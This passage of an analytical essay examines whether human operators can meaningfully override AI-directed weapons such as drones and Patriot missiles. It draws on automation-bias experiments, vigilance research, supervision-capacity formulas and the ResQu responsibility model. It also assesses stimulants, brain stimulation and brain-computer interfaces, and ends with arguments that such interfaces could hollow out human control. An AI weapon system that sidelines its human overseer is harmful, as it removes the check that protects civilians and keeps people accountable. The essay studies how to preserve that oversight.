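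The result suggests that a better display may not solve the problem, though the participants were students in a simple simulator, not fighter pilots, and no lives were at stake. In the time budget, showing the airliner's civilian code cut the pilot's diagnosis from three seconds to one, assuming the pilot looks at the code. The students had equivalent information in front of them, and most of the time they followed the aid instead.

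Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a more military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and those who knew the most were better calibrated.

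In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier study who had also attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in an easy round, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and performance during practice.

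This is encouraging, and much better than the 65% in the 1999 experiment. However, the design made the advice easier to resist, because participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, while the Patriot crew saw the symbol before they had formed any view of their own. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission. And the public made a weak comparison group, because they had got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets had got 77%.

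The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. It is sensible for a cadet to give weight to test results, but a manufacturer that tested its weapon in easy conditions could mislead them.

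The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, but this probably overstates the problem. The paper says these figures cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and it counts 516 such trials for the cadets. With AI advice in four of the nine conditions, 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each would have received advice in only about 524 trials altogether, so the 516 seem to include trials in which cadets already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch.

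### Long watches

All these participants knew that a decision was coming within seconds, whereas supervisors of real weapons may wait for hours. After the Patriot shootdowns, the general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this problem in the 1940s because British radar operators were missing submarines. He asked people to watch a pointer moving around a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. Over a two-hour session, they missed roughly 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each half hour after that. Their attention declined even though the task got no harder, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*.

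In 2013, the engineer and former Navy fighter pilot Mary Cummings and her colleagues published *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, a study in which people supervised several simulated drones for four hours, with something to do only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. Even the person with the second-best score was distracted for nearly a third of the session, and did well by checking the screen at regular intervals.

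Regular glances are enough when problems develop over minutes, but not when a drone will fire in four seconds. Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay highly vigilant while monitoring an automated system for long periods. He adds that someone who has been out of the loop is slower to notice a problem and then needs time to work out what is happening. The six seconds in the time budget are for an operator who is already paying attention.

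This affects some operators much more than others. The crew of a missile battery may see nothing unusual for weeks. A pilot flying a fighter while directing drones is less likely to be bored and more likely to have too much to do.

### How many drones can one pilot supervise?

Researchers estimate this number from two quantities. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a drone can carry on acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with it when it does need attention. While one drone is receiving attention, the others must be able to manage alone, so the maximum number is:

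N = NT ÷ IT + 1

If each drone can fly unattended for 40 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of the pilot's time, the pilot can supervise 40 ÷ 10 + 1 = 5 drones, the number in the US Air Force's early plans.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Paul Mitchell argue that this is too optimistic because drones also have to wait. The operator may be busy with another drone, may need a moment to recall what this one was doing, or may not have noticed that it needs help. They add this wait time (WT) to the formula:

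N = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone waits ten seconds on average, the pilot can supervise only three drones (40 ÷ 20 + 1). To get back to five, the air force would have to build drones that can operate unattended for 80 seconds, or cut waiting and interaction time to ten seconds combined. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulations, wait times reduced the predicted number of drones by up to 67%, mainly because operators did not notice that a drone needed attention. Even when the automation left operators to handle only exceptions, the number fell by 36%.

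The formula also assumes that the operator has nothing else to do. In the first calculation, each drone takes ten seconds out of every 50, so five drones leave the pilot no time to fly the fighter. In an earlier study of people redirecting simulated missiles, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain found that performance declined once operators were busy more than about 70% of the time. Three drones would take up 60% of the pilot's time, not counting the time spent flying.

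Averages are also a poor guide to emergencies, when several drones may need the pilot at once. Suppose five drones pick five different targets at the same moment, and the pilot needs six seconds to judge each target and has 12 seconds in which to stop any of the attacks. The pilot can check only two of the targets in that time, so the other three attacks go ahead without any human check.

Being slightly faster would not let the pilot check all five targets. A pilot who needed five seconds per target would still reach only two in time, and one who needed four would reach three. The pilot would have to judge each target in 2.4 seconds to check them all. It would be far easier to program the drones to propose one target at a time, though this would slow the attack.

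### How much does the operator contribute?

If an operator almost always agrees with the machine, it is fair to ask whether they are making any difference. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way of measuring this. Let Y be the machine's label, "target" or "not a target", and let X be the operator's decision to attack or not. The operator's share of the outcome is:

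share = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X) is an observer's uncertainty about the operator's decision before seeing the machine's label, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. The share of uncertainty remaining is zero if the observer can predict the decision exactly from the label, and 100% if the label doesn't help at all.

As an illustration, take a machine that labels half of all objects as targets, and an operator who departs from both labels equally often:

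| How often the operator follows the label | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 98% | 14% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |

Douer and Meyer then calculate the share an ideal operator would have if they knew exactly how good the machine is and combined its label with independent evidence in the best possible way. This share depends mostly on whether the person or the machine is better at telling targets from other objects. Douer and Meyer measure this ability as the distance, in standard deviations, between the average target and the average non-target on whatever scale the observer uses. When the machine's score is more than double the person's, the person's share is below 20%. When it is three times as high, the share is close to zero.

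As the machine improves, even a perfectly rational, diligent and well-trained operator defers to it more and contributes less, which is awkward for governments that promise human control. The model gives the same result whether the operator must approve each attack or can only veto it, because the operator has the same information in both cases.

The model measures how much an operator influences decisions on average, not whether that influence is good, so an operator with a low share can still be useful. Suppose an operator follows every label except one "target" label in 500, when they notice an airliner and stop the attack. Their share is about 1%, but they have saved everybody on board. The last row of the table, by contrast, describes an operator who might as well be tossing a coin. The model also ignores time, so it cannot represent an operator who would have disagreed but was too slow.

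An operator's approval rate is most useful as a warning. If a pilot has approved every one of a machine's several thousand proposals, the air force can't tell from the records whether the machine was always right or the pilot had stopped checking. It could find out by inserting false targets into exercises and counting how many the pilot rejects.

### What training and better displays can do

A fair test of augmentation would compare an augmented pilot with an unaugmented one who has good training, a good display and a manageable number of drones. Using the Patriot crews of 2003 as the comparison would make augmentation look more effective than it is, because those crews had poor information and had learned not to question the system.

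The Army improved its training after the shootdowns. Trainees now practise on similar incidents and learn how to question the Patriot's classifications. But when the Army tested new software in 2006, Hawley saw crews make many of the same mistakes, and simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still far too common. He thought the crews had not trained well enough for the test. In 2017 he reported that training times had not increased much, that the Army still moved people on before they became truly proficient, and that errors recurred when a test departed from the script. These results show that modest changes to training are not enough, but they are weaker evidence about what thorough training could achieve, since the Army had not tried it.

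The West Point results are more encouraging, but they don't prove that training was the cause. Cadets differ from other young people in many ways, and the experiment did not assign anyone to a course.

Experience with an accurate machine can make operators worse at catching its mistakes. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Operators who rarely see mistakes stop looking for them. Exercises should therefore include far more machine errors than a pilot would meet in combat.

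Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point to research suggesting that the most effective display designs get people to check the machine's output independently. Long or complicated explanations of the machine's reasoning can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. A drone's display should therefore show the airliner's code, height and route, not just a better argument for the label "hostile".

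A lighter workload helps too. In a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people watching an automated monitoring system often failed to notice when it broke down if they also had to fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel. People with no other task noticed much more reliably. An air force could give the drones to a second crew member in a two-seat fighter, or limit each pilot to two or three of them. After 2003 the Army similarly considered moving firing decisions from the two people in a Patriot battery's control van to a larger coordination centre.

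These measures require money and staff, but none of them requires a drug or an implant. Their main weakness is the time that independent checking takes. The cadets had at least seven seconds to form their own view before they saw the AI's output, and a pilot with four seconds cannot do the same. Augmentation has the most to offer when operators have only a few seconds to decide.

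## What could augmentation add to an operator's speed and accuracy?

An augmentation could help an operator stop a mistaken attack by shortening one of the steps in the six-second time budget, or by helping the operator catch more of the machine's errors without also stopping a larger number of sound attacks. Researchers have measured both kinds of effect, but rarely in people supervising weapons. Most of their volunteers did something much simpler, such as pressing a key when a signal appeared, so the results don't apply directly to a pilot with five drones.

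### Stimulant drugs

Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2025), in *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil’s effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, tested the alertness drug modafinil on 11 Belgian student pilots. Each pilot stayed awake through two nights, at least ten days apart, once on modafinil and once on a placebo. Every few hours they took a ten-minute test in which they pressed the space bar whenever a signal appeared, about 100 times. A response slower than half a second counted as a lapse.

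| | Rested, 10 a.m. | 4 a.m. on placebo | 4 a.m. on modafinil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reaction time | 322–326 ms | 383 ms | 333 ms |
| Lapses | 2–3 | 12 | 3 |

Modafinil brought tired pilots almost back to their rested level but not above it, so strictly speaking it did not augment them. Van Cutsem and colleagues add that researchers have reached little consensus on what it does for healthy people who have slept.

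The gain of 50 milliseconds is less than 1% of the six-second budget. The lapses matter more, because a pilot who overlooks a warning for a second or two may miss a four-second window altogether, and the students lapsed about four times as often on placebo as on modafinil. Modafinil would therefore help a tired pilot mainly by making them more likely to notice the problem at all.

Modafinil may also make pilots worse at judging their own condition. The students' ratings of their performance bore some relation to how fast they reacted on placebo, but not on modafinil. A pilot who cannot tell that they have slowed down may keep all five drones when they ought to hand some over. The study was small, and the students did it at home. The benefit varied a lot between people but was stable for each person, so an air force could find out beforehand which pilots the drug helps.

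Caffeine has much of the same effect as modafinil. In *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers* (2022), Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues tested 32 Dutch air force volunteers, including 21 pilots, who had been awake for about 17 hours. On separate nights, each volunteer took modafinil, 300 milligrams of caffeine or a placebo. Compared with the placebo, both drugs improved reactions on a simple test two hours after the dose. On a harder test, in which volunteers steered a dot with a joystick while watching for a hexagon, reactions improved only after four hours. Modafinil's main advantage was that it lasted longer, and volunteers did clearly better on it than on caffeine after eight hours. Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues warn that both tests are much simpler than the work in a cockpit.

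*Efficacy of Fatigue Countermeasures on Cognitive Performance and Operational Safety*, a review of research on military pilots, includes some evidence from real operations. During one deployment, pilots reported positive effects on 95% of flights with modafinil, and side effects interfered with duty in only one case. Reports like these are weaker evidence than reaction times, especially if the drug distorts people's view of their own performance. *Fatigue in Aviation* recommends sleep and naps instead, and treats stimulants as a last resort because they temporarily hide tiredness without removing it.

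### Brain stimulation

The most common method passes a weak electric current, usually one or two milliamps, between electrodes on the skin. Researchers think the current makes the brain cells under one electrode fire more readily.

*Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Augments Perceptual Sensitivity and 24-Hour Retention* (Falcone, Coffman and colleagues, 2012) tested this kind of stimulation on 37 people who were learning to spot threats. The volunteers saw pictures of war zones for two seconds each. About half the pictures contained a threat, such as a bomb behind a pile of rocks or the barely visible tip of a gun. After each answer, a short video showed whether it was right. One group received two milliamps of current for 30 minutes, mostly during training, while the other received a twentieth of that current, too little to affect the brain.

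By the end of training, the stimulated group spotted 76% of the threats and raised a false alarm on 18% of the harmless pictures. The comparison group managed only 61%, with false alarms on 35%. An override needs exactly this combination. Unlike the hurried operator in the earlier example, the stimulated group got better at telling the two kinds of picture apart. Douer and Meyer's measure of that ability, usually written *d′*, follows from the two rates:

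*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. The group averages give a *d′* of about 1.6 with stimulation and 0.7 without. The advantage was still there 24 hours later, so a pilot might receive the current during training and fly without any device.

Willmot and colleagues did not reproduce this in soldiers. They stimulated the same area of the brain in members of the Australian Army's armoured corps, who then looked for threats in military scenes. The experiment was much larger, with 98 participants, and the soldiers who received the current did no better than those who received a sham. *Transcutaneous and transcranial electrical stimulation for enhancing military performance* (van der Groen, Rafique and colleagues, 2025) reviews this experiment and 10 others from 2019 to 2024. One of the others, which tested 74 people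 and targeted a different brain area, also found no improvement in visual search. A study of 12 Iranian aviators did find an improvement, but the reviewers judged the study to be at high risk of bias. They think the simplest explanation for the conflicting results is that the effect shrinks when researchers test more people. Trained soldiers may also have less to gain than novices.

Peylo, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation over the frontal eye field has no effect*, show how a false positive can arise. An earlier study had reported that a current over a brain region involved in directing attention improved visual search, especially in people who did poorly at first. Peylo and colleagues published their plans in advance and ran two experiments, with 29 and 31 people who had to find an upside-down T among 29 other letters. The current did not improve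 search in either experiment. The people who did poorly at first improved the most in several comparisons, but this also happened under sham stimulation. People who do unusually badly on one test tend to score closer to their average on the next, which is easy to mistake for an effect of the current.

*Neurotechnology for enhancing human operation of robotic and semi-autonomous systems* is more encouraging. It highlights a 2013 US Air Force study that found a 25% improvement in visual search, as well as later work on attention and multitasking. A pilot with five drones needs to multitask, but *Military applications of transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) for enhanced multitasking performance* found only two studies of military dual-tasking. One multitasking study that van der Groen and colleagues describe reported a benefit after comparing two groups of eight people.

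The results for long watches are no better. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* lists many experiments in which brain stimulation had no effect on vigilance and several in which it helped. Van der Groen and colleagues found no evidence of improvement on Mackworth's clock test, in which people watch a pointer for occasional double steps. Stimulating the vagus nerve through the skin of the neck worked somewhat better. Twenty Air Force personnel who received it beat 20 others at multitasking and on one test of vigilance, but not on the clock test.

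An air force currently has no good reason to expect stimulation to help trained pilots catch a machine's mistakes, because Falcone and colleagues' result has not held up. If it had, stimulation would be the most useful augmentation for an override, since it would improve accuracy without surgery.

### Workload monitoring

The value of a workload monitor depends on what happens when it detects an overload. Kamienski's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* describes two American projects. The US Air Force has worked with Neurable on headphones that track attention, and Aptima is developing a helmet system that monitors helicopter pilots. Mantellassi and Madziwa caution that brain-imaging equipment is still expensive and hard to carry, which limits its use in the field.

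The AI on Britain's Tempest aircraft could take over from an overwhelmed pilot, but how far this reduces human control depends on which tasks it takes. Suppose five drones propose five targets within a few seconds, one of them a mislabelled airliner, and the monitor registers that the pilot is overloaded. The AI could give the pilot more time to look at the targets by flying the fighter and answering the radio. But if it takes over approving the targets, the pilot loses the override just when the software's output most needs checking.

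An air force could avoid this by making the drones hold fire whenever the monitor reports an overload. It would probably be reluctant to do so, since pilots will be most overloaded when the enemy is attacking.

In a post for the ICRC, Anna Gielas, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, suggests that the system could instead pass the decision to a soldier who is under less stress. This keeps a person in charge, but the new person has to notice and diagnose the problem from the beginning. If the handover comes three seconds after the error appears and the colleague needs the full six seconds, the stop command takes effect nine seconds after the error appears. The monitor would therefore have to detect the overload well before the emergency. It will also make mistakes, sometimes removing a pilot who was coping well. Gielas presents the idea as promising, not as proven in combat.

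Kamienski expects the next generation of devices to respond by stimulating the wearer's brain. That expectation seems premature, because stimulation has done poorly in the larger trials.

### Reading the intention to brake

Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) are the augmentation most likely to save time, and the best-studied example is emergency braking. In 2011, Stefan Haufe and colleagues tested drivers in a simulator with sensors on their scalps and muscles. There were 18 drivers, according to TU Berlin, which holds the data. A system that used the sensors detected emergencies 130 milliseconds earlier than one that did not, and *Put the brakes on using your brain power* (2011) attributes this mainly to the scalp electrodes. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 3.6 metres in that time, which is sometimes enough to avoid a collision.

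According to *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, the method combines the brain's response to something important, such as the brake lights of the car in front, with a signal that appears as the brain prepares to move the foot. The software therefore does not need to wait until the foot reaches the pedal.

Nguyen and Chung (2019), in *Detection of Driver Braking Intention Using EEG Signals During Simulated Driving*, report a much larger lead. Using an eight-electrode headset, they detected ten drivers' intention to brake about 600 milliseconds before the drivers acted, with 91% accuracy. That may be too early to be an intention. In *EEG-based emergency braking intention detection during simulated driving*, drivers took an average of 763 milliseconds to respond to the brake lights. If Nguyen and Chung's drivers were about as quick, the software was reacting less than 200 milliseconds after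 the lights came on, when it was more likely detecting the brain's response to the lights than a decision to stop.

Braking is also an unusually favourable case. Every driver knows what brake lights mean, so there is almost nothing to diagnose, and 130 milliseconds is about a sixth of the response time. It is only about 2% of the six seconds available to the pilot.

### Reacting to a machine's mistake

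When people see a machine make a mistake, their brains also respond within a fraction of a second. Gielas reports that researchers have used this response, called an *error-related potential*, to correct robots and AI systems, though the methods are at an early stage.

In 2017, Andres Salazar-Gomez and colleagues at Boston University and MIT had untrained volunteers in electrode caps watch a robot sort objects into two bins. If the robot reached for the wrong bin and the software detected an error response in the volunteer's brain, the robot switched to the other bin. The software classified the signal in only 10 to 30 milliseconds, but it was often wrong. When it misread a volunteer, the volunteer's brain produced another error response. A later analysis that used both responses was much more accurate, though the robot could not yet use both live.

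An MIT team improved on the design in 2018. The brain signal now only made the robot pause, and the person then pointed it to the right target with a hand gesture. This raised the robot's accuracy from about 70% to more than 97%.

Weapons designers could copy this arrangement. A drone that has not yet fired could hold for a few seconds when the pilot's brain registers an error, while the pilot decides whether to cancel. This would not work for a missile already in flight, which cannot pause. A more basic limit is that the brain responds only to errors the person perceives. A volunteer can see a robot arm moving towards the wrong bin, but a wrong label on a pilot's screen looks just like a correct one. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed the symbol on their screen, so their brains would have produced no error signal.

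### Sorting images at speed

Another line of research uses a brain response that occurs roughly 0.3 seconds after a person sees a picture that matters. A computer flashes about ten images per second, too fast for the viewer to press a button for each, and records which ones produced the response.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced results from such a system in 2012. A wide-angle camera and software searched a landscape for threats and produced 810 false alarms an hour. When DARPA added a person in an electrode cap, who viewed the suspicious images in rapid succession, false alarms fell to five an hour and the system recognised 91% of the targets. This comparison shows the value of adding a person, but not how much the cap contributed. The same person with a button and a slower display might also have rejected most of the false alarms.

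Image sorting could help a pilot who faces five targets at once. At six seconds each, the pilot would take 30 seconds to judge them all, but could glance at five pictures in half a second, and the software could then put the most doubtful one at the top of the display. The pilot would choose what to examine sooner, but each examination would take just as long. Sorting also requires pictures in which the difference is visible at a glance. An airliner beyond visual range is usually shown as a symbol on a screen, and all the hostile symbols look the same.

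### What implants can send and receive

In 2024, the American company Neuralink reported that its first patient, a man with paralysis, had used its brain implant to control a cursor at eight bits per second. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options. The company's engineers reached about ten bits per second on the same test with a mouse.

These rates give a rough estimate of how long an override command would take. A pilot with five drones can stop any one of them or do nothing, which makes six options. Choosing among six equally likely options takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, or about 0.32 seconds with the implant and 0.26 seconds with the mouse. The time budget allowed 0.3 seconds for pressing a button, so this implant would have saved a healthy pilot no time, although it is very valuable to someone who cannot move their hands. Faster implants would help, but even one that worked instantly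 could save only the 0.3 seconds.

Caps are less reliable for deliberate commands. In 2025, Bin He's group at Carnegie Mellon University had 21 healthy, experienced users control the fingers of a robotic hand by imagining finger movements. The software identified the correct finger about 81% of the time with two to choose from and 61% with three. This is good for a laboratory device that requires no surgery, but far worse than a switch for stopping a missile.

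Two-way devices can write very little into the brain so far. Gielas describes an artificial arm that stimulates the brain's touch area to convey how hard its hand is gripping. Experimental implants in the visual area have let blind volunteers see spots of light that form simple shapes or letters. A similar device could perhaps warn a pilot with a tingle in the left hand, but a vibrating seat could give the same warning without surgery. No device can yet put into a pilot's mind the knowledge that an aircraft is broadcasting a civilian code. Enemark imagines a drone's AI sending data straight into a pilot's brain, which is well beyond present technology.

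### The six-second budget again

The table below applies these results to the nearby pilot, who needed six seconds in the original budget. The last column gives the largest share of errors that the pilot could respond to in time, assuming, as before, that the windows for stopping an attack are spread evenly between zero and 20 seconds.

| Change | Time saved | New total | Errors within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
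| None | – | 6.0 s | 70% |
| Detection 130 ms earlier, as in Haufe's simulator | 0.13 s | 5.87 s | 70.7% |
| BCI replaces the hand movement entirely | 0.3 s | 5.7 s | 71.5% |
| Detection 600 ms earlier, as in Nguyen and Chung | 0.6 s | 5.4 s | 73% |
| Display shows the civilian code | 2.0 s | 4.0 s | 80% |
| Attack stops at the brain's first response | 4.8 s | 1.2 s | 94% |

Saving between 0.13 and 0.3 seconds shortens the process by about 2% to 5%. If the machine makes 20 errors in 1,000 engagements, removing the hand movement means the operator could catch 0.3 more of them, or about one in every 3,300 engagements. On the same assumptions, showing the operator the civilian code means they could catch two more per 1,000 engagements, over six times as many, and it requires a change to some software and a screen.

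Only the last row removes diagnosis and decision. It allows 0.2 seconds for the display, 0.5 for the brain to respond and the software to decode the response, and 0.5 for the link and the weapon. Skipping diagnosis and decision is the only way a BCI could save several seconds. But the system would then stop the attack whenever something startled the pilot, before the pilot knew what it was. The estimate also assumes that the display shows something that could startle the pilot.

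Saving a little time matters more when operators have only a short time to respond. If an air force knew that most of its errors left between 5.7 and six seconds to respond, removing the hand movement would let operators correct nearly all of them. Such a narrow range would be an odd coincidence, though, and the air force could get the same benefit by making its drones wait another third of a second before firing.

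### The 1,000 engagements again

In the original example, the operator caught 80% of the machine's errors and mistakenly stopped 5% of the sound attacks. Nguyen and Chung's 91% can't replace these two figures, because it measures overall accuracy, which combines missed emergencies and false alarms. If half of the test cases had been emergencies, a detector would score 91% if it caught 91% of emergencies and raised false alarms in 9% of the other cases. It would also score 91% if it caught 84% with 2% false alarms, or 98% with 16%, though these detectors would perform very differently when attached to a weapon.

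| Operator or device | Errors caught | Sound attacks stopped | Wrongful attacks prevented | Lawful attacks halted | Lawful attacks lost per wrongful one prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original operator | 80% | 5% | 16 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 91% accurate, cautious | 84% | 2% | 16.8 | 19.6 | 1.2 |
| 91% accurate, balanced | 91% | 9% | 18.2 | 88.2 | 4.8 |
| 91% accurate, eager | 98% | 16% | 19.6 | 156.8 | 8.0 |
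| 81% accurate, balanced | 81% | 19% | 16.2 | 186.2 | 11.5 |

The balanced device prevents about two more wrongful attacks than the original operator but halts 39 more lawful ones. The cautious setting prevents more wrongful attacks than the operator and halts fewer lawful ones, so a 91% detector could in principle be an improvement if its makers could set it that way. A detector trained on brake lights may not keep its accuracy when the signal is a pilot's unease about a radar track. The 81% in the last row is the two-finger result from Carnegie Mellon, treated as if one finger meant "stop" and the other "continue".

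The table also assumes that the device makes one judgement per engagement, but braking detectors have to run continuously. If a detector checked the pilot's brain once a second and raised a false alarm in 1% of checks, it would produce 36 false alarms an hour. The obvious remedy is to switch the detector on only while a drone is about to attack.

Haufe expected that any commercial system would combine brain signals with other safety technology, because false alarms can be "both annoying and dangerous". The same approach could work for weapons. Suppose a program that checks an aircraft's code, height and route catches 90% of errors and wrongly objects to 5% of sound attacks. Suppose also that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the balanced 91% detector, and that the weapon stops only when both object:

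- wrongful attacks prevented: 20 × 0.91 × 0.90 ≈ 16.4
- lawful attacks halted: 980 × 0.09 × 0.05 ≈ 4.4

The pair prevents about as many wrongful attacks as the original operator and halts far fewer lawful ones. In practice their mistakes would overlap somewhat, because whatever makes an airliner look like a bomber to the program may well fool the pilot too. Even so, this is a more plausible use for a BCI than having it stop weapons by itself. A commander who cared more about the passengers could let either objection stop the attack, but would then mistakenly stop many more lawful attacks.

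### Military programmes and forecasts

The best-known programme is DARPA's Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology, or N3. In 2019 the agency chose six teams to build two-way brain interfaces that healthy soldiers could use without surgery, and named drone control as one possible use. The aim was to come much closer to the precision of implants than an ordinary electrode cap does. Most military research of this kind was still in the laboratory in 2025, and Mantellassi and Madziwa name three obstacles to reliable use: immature components, the degradation of devices and signals by brain tissue, and an incomplete understanding of the brain.

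Official forecasts, two of which Enemark summarises, have been bolder. The US Army's *Cyborg Soldier 2050* (2019) predicted that neural implants would allow "seamless interaction" between people and weapons by 2050 or sooner, and that soldiers would control drones through such interfaces in the relatively near future. A 2021 joint report by the British and German defence ministries, looking about 30 years ahead, predicted that uncrewed systems would multiply what one person could do in battle if the interfaces between people and machines improved. Enemark calls these predictions long-range and speculative, and the performance figures give little reason to expect them to come true early.

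China is pursuing the same technology with strong state support. Gielas reports that its national strategy combines civilian research, military applications and state-backed development. In March 2025, China's national health insurance agency added fees for implanting and removing BCIs to its pricing guidelines. This is a medical measure, but analysts expect wider use in hospitals to benefit the armed forces too. Israel and Russia are also developing military BCIs.

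According to the introduction to Gielas's post, the United States and China are already field-testing BCIs, which sounds more advanced than the laboratory work that Mantellassi and Madziwa describe. Both accounts could be right, since wearing a headset on an exercise counts as a field test. Gielas gives no example of an operator using a BCI to supervise or stop a real weapon.

Private companies may move faster than either government. Besides Neuralink, Gielas points to Synchron, which places its electrodes through a blood vessel and has connected its device to Apple's Vision Pro headset and Amazon's Alexa. She thinks this compatibility with consumer products could shorten the path to military use. It would make the devices easier to install. But these companies design for patients who cannot use a keyboard or a joystick, so a device can succeed with those patients and still be slower than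 a healthy pilot using manual controls.

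## Does a brain-computer interface leave the decision with the operator?

A brain-computer interface can save a pilot several seconds only by acting before the pilot has worked out what is wrong, and it is then unclear whether the pilot has decided anything. A device that only reads the brain might act on a reaction the pilot never noticed, and one that also writes to the brain might give the pilot a judgement that came from the machine.

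### A machine's judgement that feels like a thought

Enemark is mainly worried about two-way devices. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The drone's AI sends data straight into the pilot's brain.
2. The data skip the screen and the senses, so the pilot has no experience of reading or hearing something that a machine produced.
3. The pilot comes to feel "at one" with the AI.
4. To override the AI, the pilot has to regard its output as something separate from their own judgement.
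5. The idea of overriding it therefore stops making sense to the pilot, and the drone is no longer under meaningful human control.

If the software mistakes an airliner for a bomber, a pilot who reads "hostile" on a screen can question the label. With the interface Enemark imagines, the pilot might just feel certain that the aircraft is hostile, much as people recognise a friend's face without working out whose it is.

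Enemark argues against people who expect BCIs to preserve human control. He cites Nørgaard and Linden-Vørnle, who think BCIs could keep operators in the loop and so close the responsibility gap. He also cites a RAND study which predicted that BCIs might become the only way for people to keep pace with machines in war.

The lawyers Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022), in *Cyborg Soldiers*, share some of his concern. They imagine a system that detects a threat the soldier has seen but not consciously noticed, and sends a warning directly to the brain. They compare the warning to a comrade shouting "enemy to your left". The soldier turns and fires by instinct. The system is meant to make soldiers faster, so Lubell and Al-Khateeb think it unrealistic to expect soldiers to question its calculations before firing. The soldier is formally in the loop but may only be carrying out the machine's decision.

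The fourth step of Enemark's argument is the weakest. People often override their own thoughts, and a pilot can doubt a first impression without believing that it came from somebody else. So even complete convergence would not make an override meaningless. But the pilot would no longer know that the judgement came from software that sometimes confuses large aircraft, which is a good reason to doubt it. In a four-second emergency, that may be the only reason the pilot has time to consider, so a weaker form of the argument still has some force.

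Designers could also try to block the second step by having every message from the AI arrive with a distinctive sensation, such as a tingle in the left hand, so that the pilot knows its source. Pilots might stop noticing the tingle after a thousand hours, though.

### Minotaurs and drugs

Paul Scharre has described the ideal human-machine team as a centaur, with a human head directing a stronger body. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect that in many teams an AI will direct the people, like the minotaur of Greek myth, which had a bull's head on a human body. Their reason, given in Monash University's *Cyborg soldiers of the future*, is that AI is better at the mental tasks that matter most in fighting than robots are at replacing the human body on a battlefield. An army that wanted to win would therefore leave the thinking to machines and use people to climb, carry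 and search.

Enemark borrows the minotaur image for the augmented pilot, who might end up following the AI instead of leading it. But soldiers could become minotaurs without a BCI if they always obeyed an AI speaking through an earpiece. The comparison also fits pilots less well than infantry, because robots still copy soldiers' hands and legs badly, whereas drones already fly without anyone on board. An air force keeps a person in the cockpit largely for their judgement. If the AI supplied that too, the military reason for having a pilot would mostly disappear, and the air force might keep one only to say that a human was in charge.

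Wolfendale (2008) argues in *Performance-Enhancing Technologies and Moral Responsibility in the Military* that armed forces that claim to fight ethically need people who are morally responsible for what they do. She adds that soldiers need this responsibility for their own sake, because without it they cannot have integrity or feel guilt and remorse, which she considers important for moral growth and psychological well-being. An enhancement that undermined responsibility would therefore harm both the armed forces and the soldier.

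According to Enemark, she feared that some performance-enhancing drugs could cause dissociation, a state in which people are not fully aware of what they are doing and might commit atrocities. Other writers have linked this risk to amphetamines in particular, but the evidence is mixed at best. In 2002 an American pilot who had taken the amphetamine Dexedrine killed four Canadian soldiers when he bombed them at Tarnak Farms in Afghanistan, and his defence blamed the drug. The London think tank Chatham House reports that clinical trials found no increase in risk-taking from Dexedrine during long periods without sleep. These trials don't rule out dissociation, because a person could feel detached from what they were doing without taking more risks.

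Dissociation leaves a soldier feeling too little connection with their own act. Convergence is nearly the opposite, because the pilot feels too much connection with the machine's judgement. Wolfendale argues that armed forces should not use an enhancement if it undermines responsibility, which covers both cases. Experiments are needed to establish whether a BCI undermines responsibility.

### What the experiments have and have not tested

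Nobody can yet test Enemark's central claim, because no device can write anything as complicated as "this aircraft is hostile" into a brain. The spots of light and sensations of touch that implants can produce are easy to tell from a thought. Lubell and Al-Khateeb accept that researchers still have to find out how far people could recognise data as coming from an AI and keep control of their actions.

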